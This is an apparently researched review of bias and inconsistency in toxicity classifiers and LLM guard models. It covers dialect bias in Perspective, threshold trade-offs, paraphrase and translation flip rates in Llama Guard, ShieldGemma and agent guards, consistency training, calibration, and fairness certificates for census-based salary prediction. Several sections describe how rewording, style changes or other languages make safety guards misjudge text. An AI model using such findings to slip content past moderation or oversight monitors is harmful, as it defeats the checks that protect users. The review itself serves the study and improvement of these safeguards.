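They then added 4,620 harmless Wikipedia passages to the training data, choosing passages that contained the terms most overrepresented in toxic comments. The sum fell from 74.13 to 52.94. Adding the same number of random passages raised it slightly, to 77.72, so the extra text alone didn't cause the improvement. The model still ranked ordinary comments by toxicity about as well as before.

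With 51 terms, the sum for one model can't exceed 51, so the published figures probably combine Dixon and colleagues' ten training runs of each model. If so, the average gap per term fell from about 15 percentage points to about 10, which is still large.

Template sentences are simpler than real comments, so *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, 2019) introduced a large test set of real comments in which crowdworkers had marked references to identity.

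Newer tests still find similar differences. Ghimire reports that toxic-bert scored "That Christian guy is pointing a gun at that lady" at 0.68 and the same sentence with "Muslim" instead of "Christian" at 0.90. A site with a threshold of 0.7 would flag only the second sentence. Changing a person's name can also change the score. In *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019), "I hate Justin Timberlake" scored 0.90 for toxicity and "I hate Rihanna" scored 0.69.

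### Dialect in language models

Most recent studies of language models and dialect don't test moderation directly. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) examined reward models, which score a chatbot's possible answers during training. The models' agreement with human preferences was 4% lower on average for texts in African American Language than for those in mainstream white English. The models also often gave lower scores to texts in the dialect.

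In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), six open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters tended to switch to Standard American English when continuing a text that began in African American English. The strongest trigger was negative concord, as in "ain't nobody". Because this pattern is grammatical, correcting for profanity might not stop a classifier built on such a model from treating the dialect differently.

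Toxicity classifiers may be one reason African American Language is rare in the data used to train language models. Developers use these classifiers to remove toxic text before training, and *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research showing that automated filters disproportionately remove the dialect. It makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major training datasets. These shares don't show how much the filters removed, since the dialect may have been rare in the source texts too.

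Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested moderation itself, but across languages instead of English dialects. They compared pairs of sentences that use the same slur or swear word differently. One harmless use is the reclaimed slur in "We fought hard for queer rights". HateCheck's developers ran their own suite of such tests on four older systems, which correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of reclaimed slurs. The systems handled harmless swearing almost perfectly, probably because their training data included plenty of it.

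Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems, from a simple word list to two current guard models, in 11 languages. Native speakers were better than the systems at telling harmful uses from harmless ones in 51 of the 55 system-language combinations. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with Latin letters. The gap between the best- and worst-served languages therefore grew as the systems improved.

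### Missed abuse and removed comments

A moderation system makes an error when it removes harmless text or lets harmful text pass. If s is the toxicity score and τ is the threshold for removal, the two error rates are

harmless text removed = P(s ≥ τ | harmless)

harmful text passed = P(s < τ | harmful).

Lowering τ moves some comments from "passed" to "removed" and none in the other direction. The site catches more abuse but also removes more harmless comments. Raising τ has the opposite effect.

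The invented figures below show what happens when a model scores one dialect too high. Each dialect has 900 harmless comments and 100 harmful ones, and every comment in dialect B scores 0.2 higher than its equivalent in dialect A.

| Threshold | A: harmless removed | A: harmful passed | B: harmless removed | B: harmful passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 9 | 40 | 45 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 45 | 20 | 135 | 10 |

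Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 catches 20 more harmful comments in dialect A and removes 36 more harmless ones. In dialect B, it catches 10 more harmful comments and removes 90 more harmless ones. A site could treat the two dialects equally by using 0.6 for A and 0.8 for B, but it would then have to guess each writer's dialect, which would often amount to guessing their race.

Dixon and colleagues simulated a similar case and measured the AUC, the probability that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one. The AUC was 0.93 within each of three groups of comments, but only 0.79 when they combined the groups, because comments in one group scored too high. Testing each group separately would not have revealed this. The classifiers that Sap and colleagues trained also fit the pattern, since they made more false alarms and fewer misses on African American English.

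Separate thresholds don't help if the model can't tell harmful from harmless text within a dialect or language. Sabadin and colleagues found that one system wrongly removed harmless text and missed harmful text most often in the same language. Changing the threshold to reduce one error would have increased the other. They also warn that if a filter is made less sensitive so that it wrongly removes less text in a dialect, it also protects that dialect's speakers less from abuse.

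The harm a false alarm does depends on how the site uses the score. As Dixon and colleagues point out, a site that removes every high-scoring comment makes it harder to discuss gay people. If moderators read every comment before publication and start with the highest scores, harmless comments containing "gay" might appear sooner than others.

### Ordinary edits to Wikipedia

Not every natural change causes many errors. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) tested models that answer questions about Wikipedia passages, replacing the passages with later versions written by human editors. They measured F1, which is how well a model's answer overlaps with the correct one. Among 16 models from the BERT family, the largest relative drop in F1 was 3.06%, for one model on the answerable questions in one dataset. The largest drop on a whole dataset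 was 1.52%.

These results may not carry over to toxicity detection. Wu and colleagues kept a new passage only if at least one question's annotated answers still appeared in it, which excluded many edits that could have caused errors. In a short comment, the edited word may be the only one that matters, but these passages were at least 500 characters long, and an edit to one sentence often had nothing to do with the question. In a sample of answerable questions, the sentence containing the answer was unchanged in 71.5% of cases where models stayed correct and 34.5% of cases where at least one model started to fail.

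An average over everyone's edits can also hide regular failures on one dialect. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, recommend estimating which changes are likely for each input and calculating the chance that they alter the prediction. Their method works only for data with few variables, so it can't be applied directly to text. Applying the same idea to moderation would mean testing a system on the wording each group of users is likely to produce.

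### Perspective from 2017 to 2026

These errors are hard to track in Perspective because the service keeps changing. Jigsaw launched it in February 2017. That August, it gave "I am a man" a toxicity score of 0.20, and the score rose as testers added identity words, according to *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020). Jigsaw published its own findings about identity terms and later supported a public competition based on about 2 million comments from Civil Comments, according to its *Research* page. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* describes the service as greatly improved by 2020.

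In 2018, Perspective used a convolutional network. A newer version uses Charformer, a transformer that reads characters and doesn't need a fixed vocabulary of word pieces. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) explains that researchers developed such alternatives because word-piece models handle altered spellings and mixed scripts badly.

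Users of Perspective often couldn't tell which version had produced a score. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing version numbers or a list of changes. When other researchers rescored a collection of 100,000 sentence beginnings from the web, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models in a toxicity benchmark. The totals don't show whether Perspective had become more accurate, because it may have stopped flagging harmless text, started missing toxic text, or both.

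Hartmann and colleagues cite studies in which Perspective disproportionately flagged African American English, reclaimed slurs and replies arguing against hate speech, but missed hatred that readers need background knowledge to recognise. Its scores also varied by language. In a 2021 study, it gave an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. A threshold low enough to catch the Hindi word would also have flagged "I am a man" at the score Perspective gave that sentence in 2017.

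In its notice announcing the Perspective API shutdown, Jigsaw says it won't directly help users move to another service. It stopped accepting new usage requests after February 2026. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts so that researchers can still compare new classifiers with the old service, but outsiders will no longer be able to test how Perspective scores a new spelling or dialect.

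The alternatives have some of the same weaknesses. Hartmann and colleagues point out that detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's data and that OpenAI can change its moderation model while keeping the same model name. Llama Guard and some other guard models let a site write its own definition of unsafe content, but changing that definition can alter the results just as a new model version can.

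## Guard models that score paraphrases of one answer differently

Guard models screen what goes into and comes out of a chatbot. Most are language models with a billion or more parameters, so they might handle rewording better than BERT does. Pinneri and Louizos tested this in November 2025 on six open guard models: a small and a large version each of Meta's Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and Google's ShieldGemma. They didn't search for wordings that fool the guards, so the study is closer to a test of natural rewording than to an attack.

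### Flip rates in three bands of scores

The texts were answers to prompts from ToxiGen, the set of statements about minority groups. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 with 4 billion parameters, paraphrased each answer and then checked whether the paraphrases kept its meaning. Each guard scored every version from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe).

Pinneri and Louizos grouped the answers into three bands by the score of the original wording. Answers below 0.25 count as confidently unsafe, those from 0.25 to 0.75 as ambiguous, and the rest as confidently safe. The table gives the label flip rate in each band at a threshold of 0.5, before and after the researchers retrained each guard to be more consistent.

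| Guard model | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.00% → 7.32% | 76.92% → 46.26% | 0.80% → 0.96% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.00% → 22.22% | 83.33% → 60.75% | 0.25% → 0.56% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 35.71% → 9.03% | 48.58% → 36.16% | 0.77% → 0.44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60.00% → 0% | 23.55% → 15.81% | 0.06% → 0% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.12% → 3.03% | 51.35% → 16.21% | 0.49% → 0.50% |
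| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.90% → 5.26% | 50.00% → 42.47% | 0.58% → 0.28% |

Before retraining, half of the answers that Llama Guard 3 8B confidently labelled unsafe had a paraphrase that it labelled safe, but that half is probably very few answers. The paper also gives a flip rate of 59.09% for all answers that this model scored below 0.5, which matches 13 out of 22, and a further set of rates after rescaling the scores. The smallest whole numbers that fit all these percentages are 18 confidently unsafe answers (9 flipped), 12 ambiguous ones (10 flipped) and about 2,030 confidently safe ones (5 flipped). The same calculation for the 1B version gives 28, 26 and about 2,000 answers, which add up to nearly the same total.

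If 9 of 18 answers flipped, the true rate could plausibly be between 26% and 74%, so differences between guards in the "confidently unsafe" column mean little. Across all answers, only about 1.2% flipped with Llama Guard 3 8B.

Some of those flips may have corrected a wrong label. When a guard labels 99% of answers safe, the few with low scores will include harmless ones that contain an alarming word. If a paraphrase drops that word, the guard labels it correctly, but the change still counts as a flip.

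### Paraphrases that change the meaning

In the paper's lead example, a plain refusal scored 0.98, while a refusal that described the conversation as unsafe scored 0.41. A guard model that also receives the user's request already has the evidence of whether that request was dangerous, so the refusal's description can't justify a lower score for the reply.

Such large drops were unusual for refusals. Pinneri and Louizos tried 19 rewordings of a stock refusal as replies to many prompts. Llama Guard 3 8B usually scored "Let's move on to another topic, shall we?" almost as high as the original, with averages of 0.962 and 0.999, but for at least one prompt the gap was 0.98.

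Replies that express agreement are a fairer test of meaning. "That's a great point" is harmless after a remark about gardening and unsafe after a racist one, so the right label depends on the prompt. Rewording the reply as "You're not wrong, at all" shouldn't change the label, but it lowered the guard model's score by as much as 0.64.

Other pairs shouldn't have counted as paraphrases. Llama Guard 3 8B gave "They are required to return to their respective national jurisdictions" a score of 0.50 and "They should go back to their own country" a score of 0.02. The first sentence could describe a legal obligation, while the second is a common xenophobic demand. In another pair, "Don't let anyone in" scored 0.21 and "Prevent any unauthorized access" scored 0.90, but the second instruction still allows authorised people in. Giving both sentences in either pair the same score would ignore a real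 difference in meaning.

The checking model accepted these pairs as equivalent, which fits its results on a standard test. Pinneri and Louizos gave it 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5. Only 64% of the pairs it accepted had a rating of at least 4 ("very similar"), and it rejected 43% of the pairs with such a rating. When only its most confident answers were accepted, 92% of the accepted pairs were rated at least 4, but the model found just 6.5% of all the pairs rated that highly.

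The 64% may be too low for this study. Only about a quarter of the test pairs were true paraphrases, and a model generating paraphrases should produce a higher share. If three quarters of its outputs were valid and the filter made errors at the same rates as in the test, about 94% of the accepted outputs would be valid.

However, that estimate assumes that the checker judges its own sentences as well as those written by others. If Qwen wrote "Prevent any unauthorized access" because it represents the two commands as equivalent, it is likely to approve the sentence for the same reason. One invalid paraphrase can make an answer count as flipped, so even a small share of them can inflate the rate. Other researchers discovered the similar problem with synonyms in attacks on BERT only by asking people. Paraphrases from a single author also share habits of wording, and people's rewordings will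 vary in ways that Qwen's don't. Pinneri and Louizos themselves call for tests on human-written paraphrases.

### One target score for each set

The remedy that Pinneri and Louizos propose is consistency training, which teaches a guard to give all versions of a text the same score. Unlike adversarial training, it uses no correct labels. They first score the paraphrase sets with the original guard and filter them by how much the scores vary. Training then repeats these steps:

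1. The guard scores each version in a set, which gives p₁ to pₙ.
2. A rule combines these scores into one target, p̂.
3. The training measures the average distance from the target, (1/n) × Σ |pᵢ − p̂|.
4. It adjusts a small number of added weights to reduce that distance, and leaves the guard's original weights alone.

The result depends on the rule in step 2. Suppose that a hateful answer and its four paraphrases have safety scores of 0.10, 0.25, 0.35, 0.90 and 0.95 (invented figures). The guard classifies three versions correctly and gets two badly wrong. The two wrong scores raise the mean to 0.51, so training towards the mean would teach the guard to label all five versions safe.

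The median, 0.35, gives the right label here only because the guard was right about most versions. If the middle score had been 0.60, the median would have given the wrong label.

Pinneri and Louizos instead use what they call a skew-aware conservative target, which takes account of how lopsided the scores are. They cite the statistician Arthur Bowley, whose coefficient of skewness compares the median Q₂ with the lower and upper quartiles:

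(Q₃ + Q₁ − 2Q₂) / (Q₃ − Q₁) = (0.90 + 0.25 − 0.70) / 0.65 ≈ 0.69.

A positive value means that the scores above the median are more spread out than those below it, a sign that a few high scores are pulling up the mean. A conservative rule would then set a lower target. Using the lower quartile as a simple stand-in for such a rule gives a target of 0.25, which doesn't change if the middle score rises to 0.60. Training would then pull the two wrong scores down.

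If the same five scores belonged to a harmless answer, though, the low target would train the guard to block every version. The training method cannot distinguish these cases. "Prevent any unauthorized access" seems to be an example. Its score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 after training, which turned a correct label into a false alarm.

A related method avoids this problem by starting from a version that the model already handles correctly. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) applies it to chatbots themselves. The chatbot already refuses a plainly worded harmful request, and training teaches it to refuse in the same way when the request is put inside a role-play or a hypothetical scenario. For ToxiGen answers, however, nobody has said which version in a set has the right score.

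### Fewer flips in small bands, more in the large one

The average label flip rate across the three bands and six guards fell by 59%, from 36.08% to 14.90%. Accuracy on BeaverTails, a separate safety benchmark, rose for all six guards, by 1.7 percentage points on average. The average F1 score on BeaverTails rose from 0.716 before training to 0.719 with the conservative target, but fell to 0.711 with the mean or median. Both sizes of ShieldGemma remained below 50% accuracy, so their greater consistency is of little use on that benchmark.

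The 59% reduction gives each band equal weight, even though one band may hold a dozen answers and another 2,000. Splitting the answers at the threshold of 0.5, as the table below does, gives different results. The table also shows results for the confidently safe answers when the paraphrases used styles that the training hadn't covered, such as pirate talk and mock-archaic English.

| Guard model | Labelled unsafe | Labelled safe | Confidently safe, unseen styles |
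|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 79.49% → 36.78% | 1.29% → 2.90% | 13.26% → 17.04% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 59.09% → 50.00% | 0.54% → 1.59% | 6.47% → 10.04% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 67.44% → 46.84% | 4.28% → 3.63% | 49.44% → 30.29% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 79.66% → 65.35% | 1.48% → 2.33% | 18.90% → 26.85% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 63.64% → 33.80% | 0.84% → 3.56% | 11.52% → 10.18% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 59.38% → 35.71% | 1.09% → 1.78% | 9.69% → 3.97% |

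After training, flips became more common among answers labelled safe for five of the six guards. In unseen styles, they became more common among confidently safe answers for both Llama Guards and the larger Granite Guardian. If the estimated band sizes are right, the number of answers that flipped with Llama Guard 3 8B in the ordinary test rose from about 24 to nearly 80. This is probably because training lowered many scores. The ambiguous band seems to have grown from about 12 answers to 107, and ambiguous answers flip easily.

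A guard that starts to catch some versions of a hateful answer will flip more often than one that passes them all, so more flips don't necessarily mean a worse guard. The higher accuracy on BeaverTails suggests that some of the lower scores were improvements. But the evidence doesn't show that the training generally made the guards' labels more consistent.

Training can also narrow the gap between two scores without making their labels match. Llama Guard 3 8B gave a sentence against displaying the Mexican flag in the United States a score of 0.21, and its pirate version 0.85. Training changed the scores to 0.56 and 0.44, which narrowed the gap from 0.64 to 0.12. The labels still differed, because the original had changed from unsafe to safe and the pirate version from safe to unsafe.

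### Calibration

A guard is well calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. Of the answers that it labels safe with 80% confidence, about 80% should be safe. Researchers usually measure this with the expected calibration error, or ECE. They group predictions into bins by confidence and compute

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. Lower is better. Guards tend to do badly on this measure: *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested nine of them on 12 benchmarks and found that they were overconfident.

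Pinneri and Louizos report that consistency training also improves calibration. On BeaverTails, calibration error fell from 0.283 to 0.185 for the smaller Llama Guard and from 0.256 to 0.183 for the larger one. ShieldGemma improved less. But for Granite Guardian, which started with the best calibration, the error rose from 0.047 to 0.089 in the small version and from 0.087 to 0.127 in the large one. So the training improved calibration in the overconfident guards and worsened it in the others, perhaps because it lowers extreme scores whether or not they are justified.

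They also claim a link in the other direction, from better calibration to fewer flips, and this is much weaker. The usual way to correct overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides the log-odds of each score by a constant T:

p_T = σ( ln(p / (1 − p)) / T ),

where σ is the sigmoid function. With T = 5, the value that they found for Llama Guard, the refusals' scores of 0.98 and 0.41 become 0.69 and 0.48. The scores are closer together, but one is still above 0.5 and the other below it. This holds for every score and every positive T, as Pinneri and Louizos point out, so temperature scaling can't remove a single flip at that threshold.

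The flip rates within the bands do change. Scaling lowered the rate among ShieldGemma 2B's ambiguous answers from 51.35% to 3.00% because it moved many stable answers into the ambiguous band.

Calibration can show which labels to distrust. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) tested models that judge the quality of answers, using about 100,000 prompts with added cues, such as an appeal to authority. Each additional 0.1 in a verdict's margin roughly halved the odds that a cue would flip it. A moderation system could therefore pass low-margin cases to a person or a stronger model.

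This works only if the scores stay meaningful on new kinds of text. *UniGuard* (2026) set a confidence threshold so that a guard would decide at least 80% of cases by itself. Without special training for calibration, the guard decided only 34% to 42% of cases on three new benchmarks and would have passed the rest on. Some guards also rarely produce middling scores. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that 99.8% of the scores from a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict were at 0 or 1. High accuracy doesn't guarantee reliable confidence either. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate guards it compared but had less reliable scores.

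### Rewording a request to an AI agent

In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) report flip rates far lower than those for confidently unsafe answers. They tested 19 guards for AI agents. Before each action, such as a bank transfer, the guard reads the user's request and the agent's history and decides whether to block the action. They reworded 58 requests in six ways, including typing errors, a terse style, a wordy and polite style, and a human paraphrase, and left everything else unchanged across 1,220 actions with known labels. Two language models from different companies checked that each rewording kept the same task, and a person read all the English versions.

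Demirkiran and Ernstberger also tested a version of each request that differed only in its spaces, a control that most such studies lack. One guard, gpt-oss-120b, changed 12.7% of its verdicts on that version. Without the control, those changes would have looked like sensitivity to wording. After subtracting the rate at which each guard changed its verdicts on the control, they found that rewording altered at most 1.4% of the verdicts of any general-purpose model. For two guards built for agents, the figures were 1.8% and 3.5%.

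These percentages are averages over rewordings, while Pinneri and Louizos count an answer if the verdict flips for any of its paraphrases, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. The task was also easier, because the guard often didn't need the reworded request. In about 60% of cases the agent's history repeated most of the request, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most accurate guard, gave the same verdicts when the researchers removed the request. Pinneri and Louizos, by contrast, reworded the text that the guard had to judge.

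Translation had a larger effect than rewording. ShieldAgent, one of the specialised guards, changed 12.1% of its verdicts when the request was in Swahili, compared with 1.6% on the control. Nemotron Nano 9B caught 54% of unsafe actions when the request was in English and 7.4 percentage points fewer when it was in Amharic. Some individual requests had much larger effects than the averages. Another guard, TS-Guard, went from blocking 12% of the agent's actions to 92% when a request for a hotel recommendation in Paris was in Turkish.

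Guard models also differ in tests on chatbot replies. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) reports that retelling replies as stories raised the error rates of several safety judges, although people's judgements of the replies hardly changed. In *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026), changing only the tone flipped 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's correct verdicts, while the verdicts of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard changed no more than they did when it was given the same text twice.

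### False alarms on harmless requests

Inconsistency also affects people whose harmless requests sound dangerous. For *When Safety Blocks Sense*, Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) collected about 10,000 such requests in groups of paraphrases. One guard rejected 97.2% of them and another rejected 2.4%. By the researchers' measure, every rejection by either guard was inconsistent with the acceptance of similar requests.

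That result is hard to interpret. The measure compares each rejected request with the five most similar accepted ones, wherever they come from. One guard accepted only 303 requests, so it often can't have accepted a real paraphrase of the one it rejected. The standard for paraphrases was also loose. It required a sentence similarity of only 0.60, and in tests TextFooler's filter let antonyms through at much higher thresholds.

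*Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* (Punjabi) tested five guards on paraphrases of 150 harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. At their default thresholds, the guards wrongly rejected between 5% and 92% of the paraphrases. Punjabi tested consistency separately by ranking the scores within each set of paraphrases. If wording made no difference, each version would be equally likely to take any rank, but the ranks were clearly uneven for all five guards.

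Punjabi's remedy sets a separate threshold for each request, based on the scores of its paraphrases. This reduced false alarms to 11–23%, but the share of real attacks that the guards detected also fell, from 36–100% to 10–42%. A likely reason is that paraphrases of a harmful request also score as harmful, so the request doesn't stand out from them and a threshold based on their scores lets it pass.

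## Salary prediction from census sentences: proving that gender words do not change the result

A model that gives twenty paraphrases the same label may still label the twenty-first differently. A certificate is a proof that the label stays the same for every allowed wording. In *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2026) computed certificates for small transformers that predict from a description of a person whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. They report that for 90% of the sentences they tested, no change of gender word could alter the prediction.

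This result depends heavily on how Chen and colleagues trained the model before the proof: they made its embeddings of "male" and "female" almost identical.

### From a census row to a sentence

The descriptions come from Adult, a table of 48,842 people with 14 attributes each, such as age, sex, race and occupation. Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker extracted it from US census records and donated it to a public repository in 1996, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) traced the records to the 1994 Current Population Survey, which interviews about 60,000 households a month. They also found more than 300 papers on algorithmic fairness that use the table.

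The prediction has little practical use, and *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* calls the task contrived. It appeals to researchers because the table records sex and race alongside an outcome that differs between groups. In 1994, about 24% of Americans with an income received more than $50,000, but only 11% of women with an income did. Sex therefore helps predict the label, and a model trained without precautions is likely to use it.

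Transformers read text, so Chen and colleagues put ten of the attributes into a fixed sentence. One row describes a divorced white woman who left school after seventh or eighth grade and works 40 hours a week in a factory. Part of her sentence reads "occupation is Machine-op-inspct, sex is female, marital status is Divorced". The next field, "relationship", is "Unmarried" for her, but it can be "Husband" or "Wife" for married people. The sentence leaves out age and income.

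Chen and colleagues enlarged the training data with copies in which they swapped about 30% of the words for WordNet synonyms. This raised accuracy from 80% to around 90%, although part of the gain would be spurious if copies of the same row ended up in both the training and test data.

The models have the same basic design as BERT but are tiny. Each word piece has an embedding of 8 numbers, compared with 768 in the smaller BERT, and the text passes through 8 or 10 layers, which Chen and colleagues call blocks. The embedding table holds about 244,000 numbers (30,522 word pieces times 8). If the blocks follow the usual design, they add only a few thousand more, whereas the smaller BERT has 110 million numbers in total.

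### Moving "male" next to "female"

Chen and colleagues train the embeddings first, before the model sees any incomes. They use contrastive learning, which pulls chosen pairs of words together and pushes other pairs apart. For two words at a distance d, the training tries to reduce

L(y, d) = (1 − y) × αd + y × max(0, m − d),

where y is 0 if the words belong together and 1 if they don't. The constant α sets the strength of the pull. The margin m is the distance beyond which the training stops pushing unrelated words apart.

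For the 10-block model, α is 1,000 and m is 1. Training reduced the distance between "man" and "woman" from 0.0322 to 0.0005, which cut their loss from 32.2 to 0.5. It increased the distance between "woman" and "ocean" from 0.018 to 0.238, which cut their loss from 0.98 to 0.76. With these settings, the loss pulls gender words together far more strongly than it pushes unrelated words apart.

To build the pairs, Chen and colleagues matched each male-associated word with "woman", "female" and 50 to 100 other female-associated words. They drew the unrelated words from a general English vocabulary. A second round of training used WordNet synonyms and left out all gender words to avoid disturbing the first round.

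They then froze the embeddings, so that training on incomes changed only the later parts of the model. By contrast, a comparison model learned its embeddings only from the income labels, and "male" and "female" ended up 0.758 apart. The nearest words to "female" included "service", "handler" and "farming", which come from mostly low-paid job categories. Those nearest to "male" included "husband", "inc" and "specialty". The network seems to have arranged words partly by the incomes that go with them. Chen and colleagues couldn't certify a single sentence for this model.

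In the prepared embeddings, "male" and "female" differ by at most about 0.0003 in any of their eight numbers. The table's values range from −1.70 to 1.74, so the largest difference is about 1/11,000 of that range.

### A box around every word

The proof has to cover every replacement word without testing each one. Chen and colleagues do this by letting each number in each word's embedding vary by up to ε in either direction, which puts a box around each embedding. If the prediction stays the same throughout the boxes, it stays the same for every combination of replacement words whose embeddings lie inside them.

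A box contains infinitely many points, so the verifier, the program that looks for the proof, can't run the model on each one. It pushes the whole set through the network instead, in the form of a zonotope. This is a shape described by a centre c and a list of directions g₁ to g_q:

{ c + β₁g₁ + … + β_q g_q : every β lies between −1 and 1 }.

Engineers had used zonotopes since 2005 to check systems that combine software with physical processes, and researchers first applied them to neural networks in 2018, according to *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021).

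A small invented example shows their advantage over plain ranges. Take two inputs, a = 1 + 0.1β₁ and b = 0.5 + 0.1β₂. One layer computes a + b and a − b, and the next adds those two results. A verifier that keeps only ranges finds that a + b lies between 1.3 and 1.7 and a − b between 0.3 and 0.7, so their sum could be anything from 1.6 to 2.4. A zonotope keeps the factors:

(1.5 + 0.1β₁ + 0.1β₂) + (0.5 + 0.1β₁ − 0.1β₂) = 2 + 0.2β₁.

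The uncertainty about b cancels out, and the range shrinks to 1.8 to 2.2, which is exactly right.

Steps that only add numbers and multiply them by fixed weights keep a zonotope exact, but attention also multiplies uncertain numbers by each other. For example,

(1 + 0.1β₁) × (1 + 0.1β₂) = 1 + 0.1β₁ + 0.1β₂ + 0.01β₁β₂.

The last term doesn't fit the definition of a zonotope, so the verifier can replace it with 0.01β₃, where β₃ is a new factor that varies independently. The new shape contains every value that can occur, plus some that can't, such as 1.19 when β₁ and β₂ are both 1 and the true product is 1.21. Other steps, such as softmax, need similar approximations.

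After the last layer, the verifier checks whether the whole shape lies on one side of the boundary between the two labels. If it does, the proof is complete. Otherwise, a real input may change the prediction, or the shape may cross the boundary only because the approximations added impossible values.

A binary search then finds the largest ε for which the proof succeeds. Suppose the search covers the range from 0 to 0.001. The proof succeeds at 0.0005 and 0.00075 but fails at 0.000875, so the search next tries 0.0008125, halfway between the last two values. For the first sentence in the test, the search ended at 0.00086.

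### Forty-five of fifty sentences

The last step compares this radius with the distance to the words that the certificate is supposed to cover. Chen and colleagues define

δ = the largest ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖∞ over the words i of interest and their related words j,

where z is a word's embedding and the double bars stand for the largest difference in any one of the eight numbers. A sentence earns a certificate if δ is no greater than its radius. The fairness score is the share of sentences that earn one.

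In the salary test, the words of interest are "male" and "female", and the related words are the 50 nearest neighbours of each. The farthest neighbour is 0.0003 away from its word. The table shows the five sentences that failed and two that passed.

| Sentence | Largest provable radius | Certified at δ = 0.0003 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000861 | yes |
| 32 | 0.000317 | yes |
| 3, 21 and 38 | 0.000295 each | no |
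| 10 | 0.000281 | no |
| 45 | 0.000196 | no |

The other 43 sentences also passed, which makes 45 of 50, or 90%.

Four of the five failures were very close, and the published value of δ isn't precise enough to determine whether they failed. The distances appear to be rounded to four decimal places, so the true δ could be between 0.00025 and 0.00035. At 0.00029, sentences 3, 21 and 38 would pass, raising the score to 96%, while at 0.00032, sentence 32 would fail, lowering it to 88%. The sample is also small, so even with an exact δ, a score of 45 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate between about 79% and 96%.

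The paper is inconsistent about where the sentences came from. It calls them a held-out test set, meaning the model hadn't seen them in training, but also says that Chen and colleagues drew them at random from the training set, 25 for each label. If the second description is right, the score may be too high, because models tend to be more confident about examples they have trained on, and confident predictions are easier to certify. An appendix mentions 20 sentences of 20 tokens each, yet its tables list 50 sentences, and the paper's example sentence has 43 words. The count of 20 sentences may be left over from an earlier version of the paper, which gave fairness scores of 100% for salary prediction and 75% for toxicity, both of which are possible with 20 sentences.

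The 10-block model matched the 8-block model's 88% accuracy, but its fairness score was only 12%, or 6 sentences out of 50. Both models used a distance of 0.0003. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may be harder to verify, or that this one may really be unfair. They treat an unverified model as unfair until someone proves otherwise, but say their aim was to build a framework for such checks, not to certify every model. They think a low score suggests that a model may need more training.

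Treating unproven models as unfair is a reasonable rule for deciding what to deploy, but it doesn't make the 12% evidence of bias. Each extra block adds approximations, which alone could explain the drop. For the simplest swap, this would be easy to check by changing "male" to "female" or the reverse in the 44 uncertified sentences and running the model again.

### What running the model twice would show

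It is unclear how much the proof adds, because the salary test has few gender words and every substitution could be checked directly. Replacing "male" with each of its 50 neighbours takes 50 more runs of the model. If the relationship field also changes and has as many options, there are 51 × 51 = 2,601 versions of the sentence, which a model of this size could classify very quickly. Checking them all would give an exact answer for every sentence, while the zonotope method leaves some undecided.

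A box proof is worthwhile when many words can change at once, because the number of combinations grows rapidly. Chen and colleagues give this as their reason for using one. The 90% applies only to gender words, although they describe the certificates as covering synonyms too. Ordinary synonyms are too far apart in these embeddings. The closest of the four pairs the paper lists is "big" and "large", at 0.0027, but the largest radius for any salary sentence is 0.00095, so none of the certificates would cover even that replacement.

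"Husband" and "wife" are 0.0006 apart, twice the δ that Chen and colleagues used, so that δ doesn't cover a swap between them either. "Wife" is one of the 50 neighbours of both "male" and "female", but "husband" isn't. This matters because the more natural counterfactual for a married man changes both his sex and his relationship. Changing only the sex field produces someone whose sex is female and whose relationship is "Husband". Since the verifier puts a box around every word, a sentence would pass this stricter test if its published radius is at least 0.0006. Of the 50 sentences, 39 would pass, a score of 78%.

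The neighbours also include words with little or no connection to gender, such as "deer", "lion" and "busch". Chen and colleagues inspected the lists and judged these words few enough to ignore. They added that some, such as "bull" and "stud", can suggest a gender. The extra words hardly matter for the salary test, because an extra neighbour can only increase δ, which makes a certificate harder to obtain.

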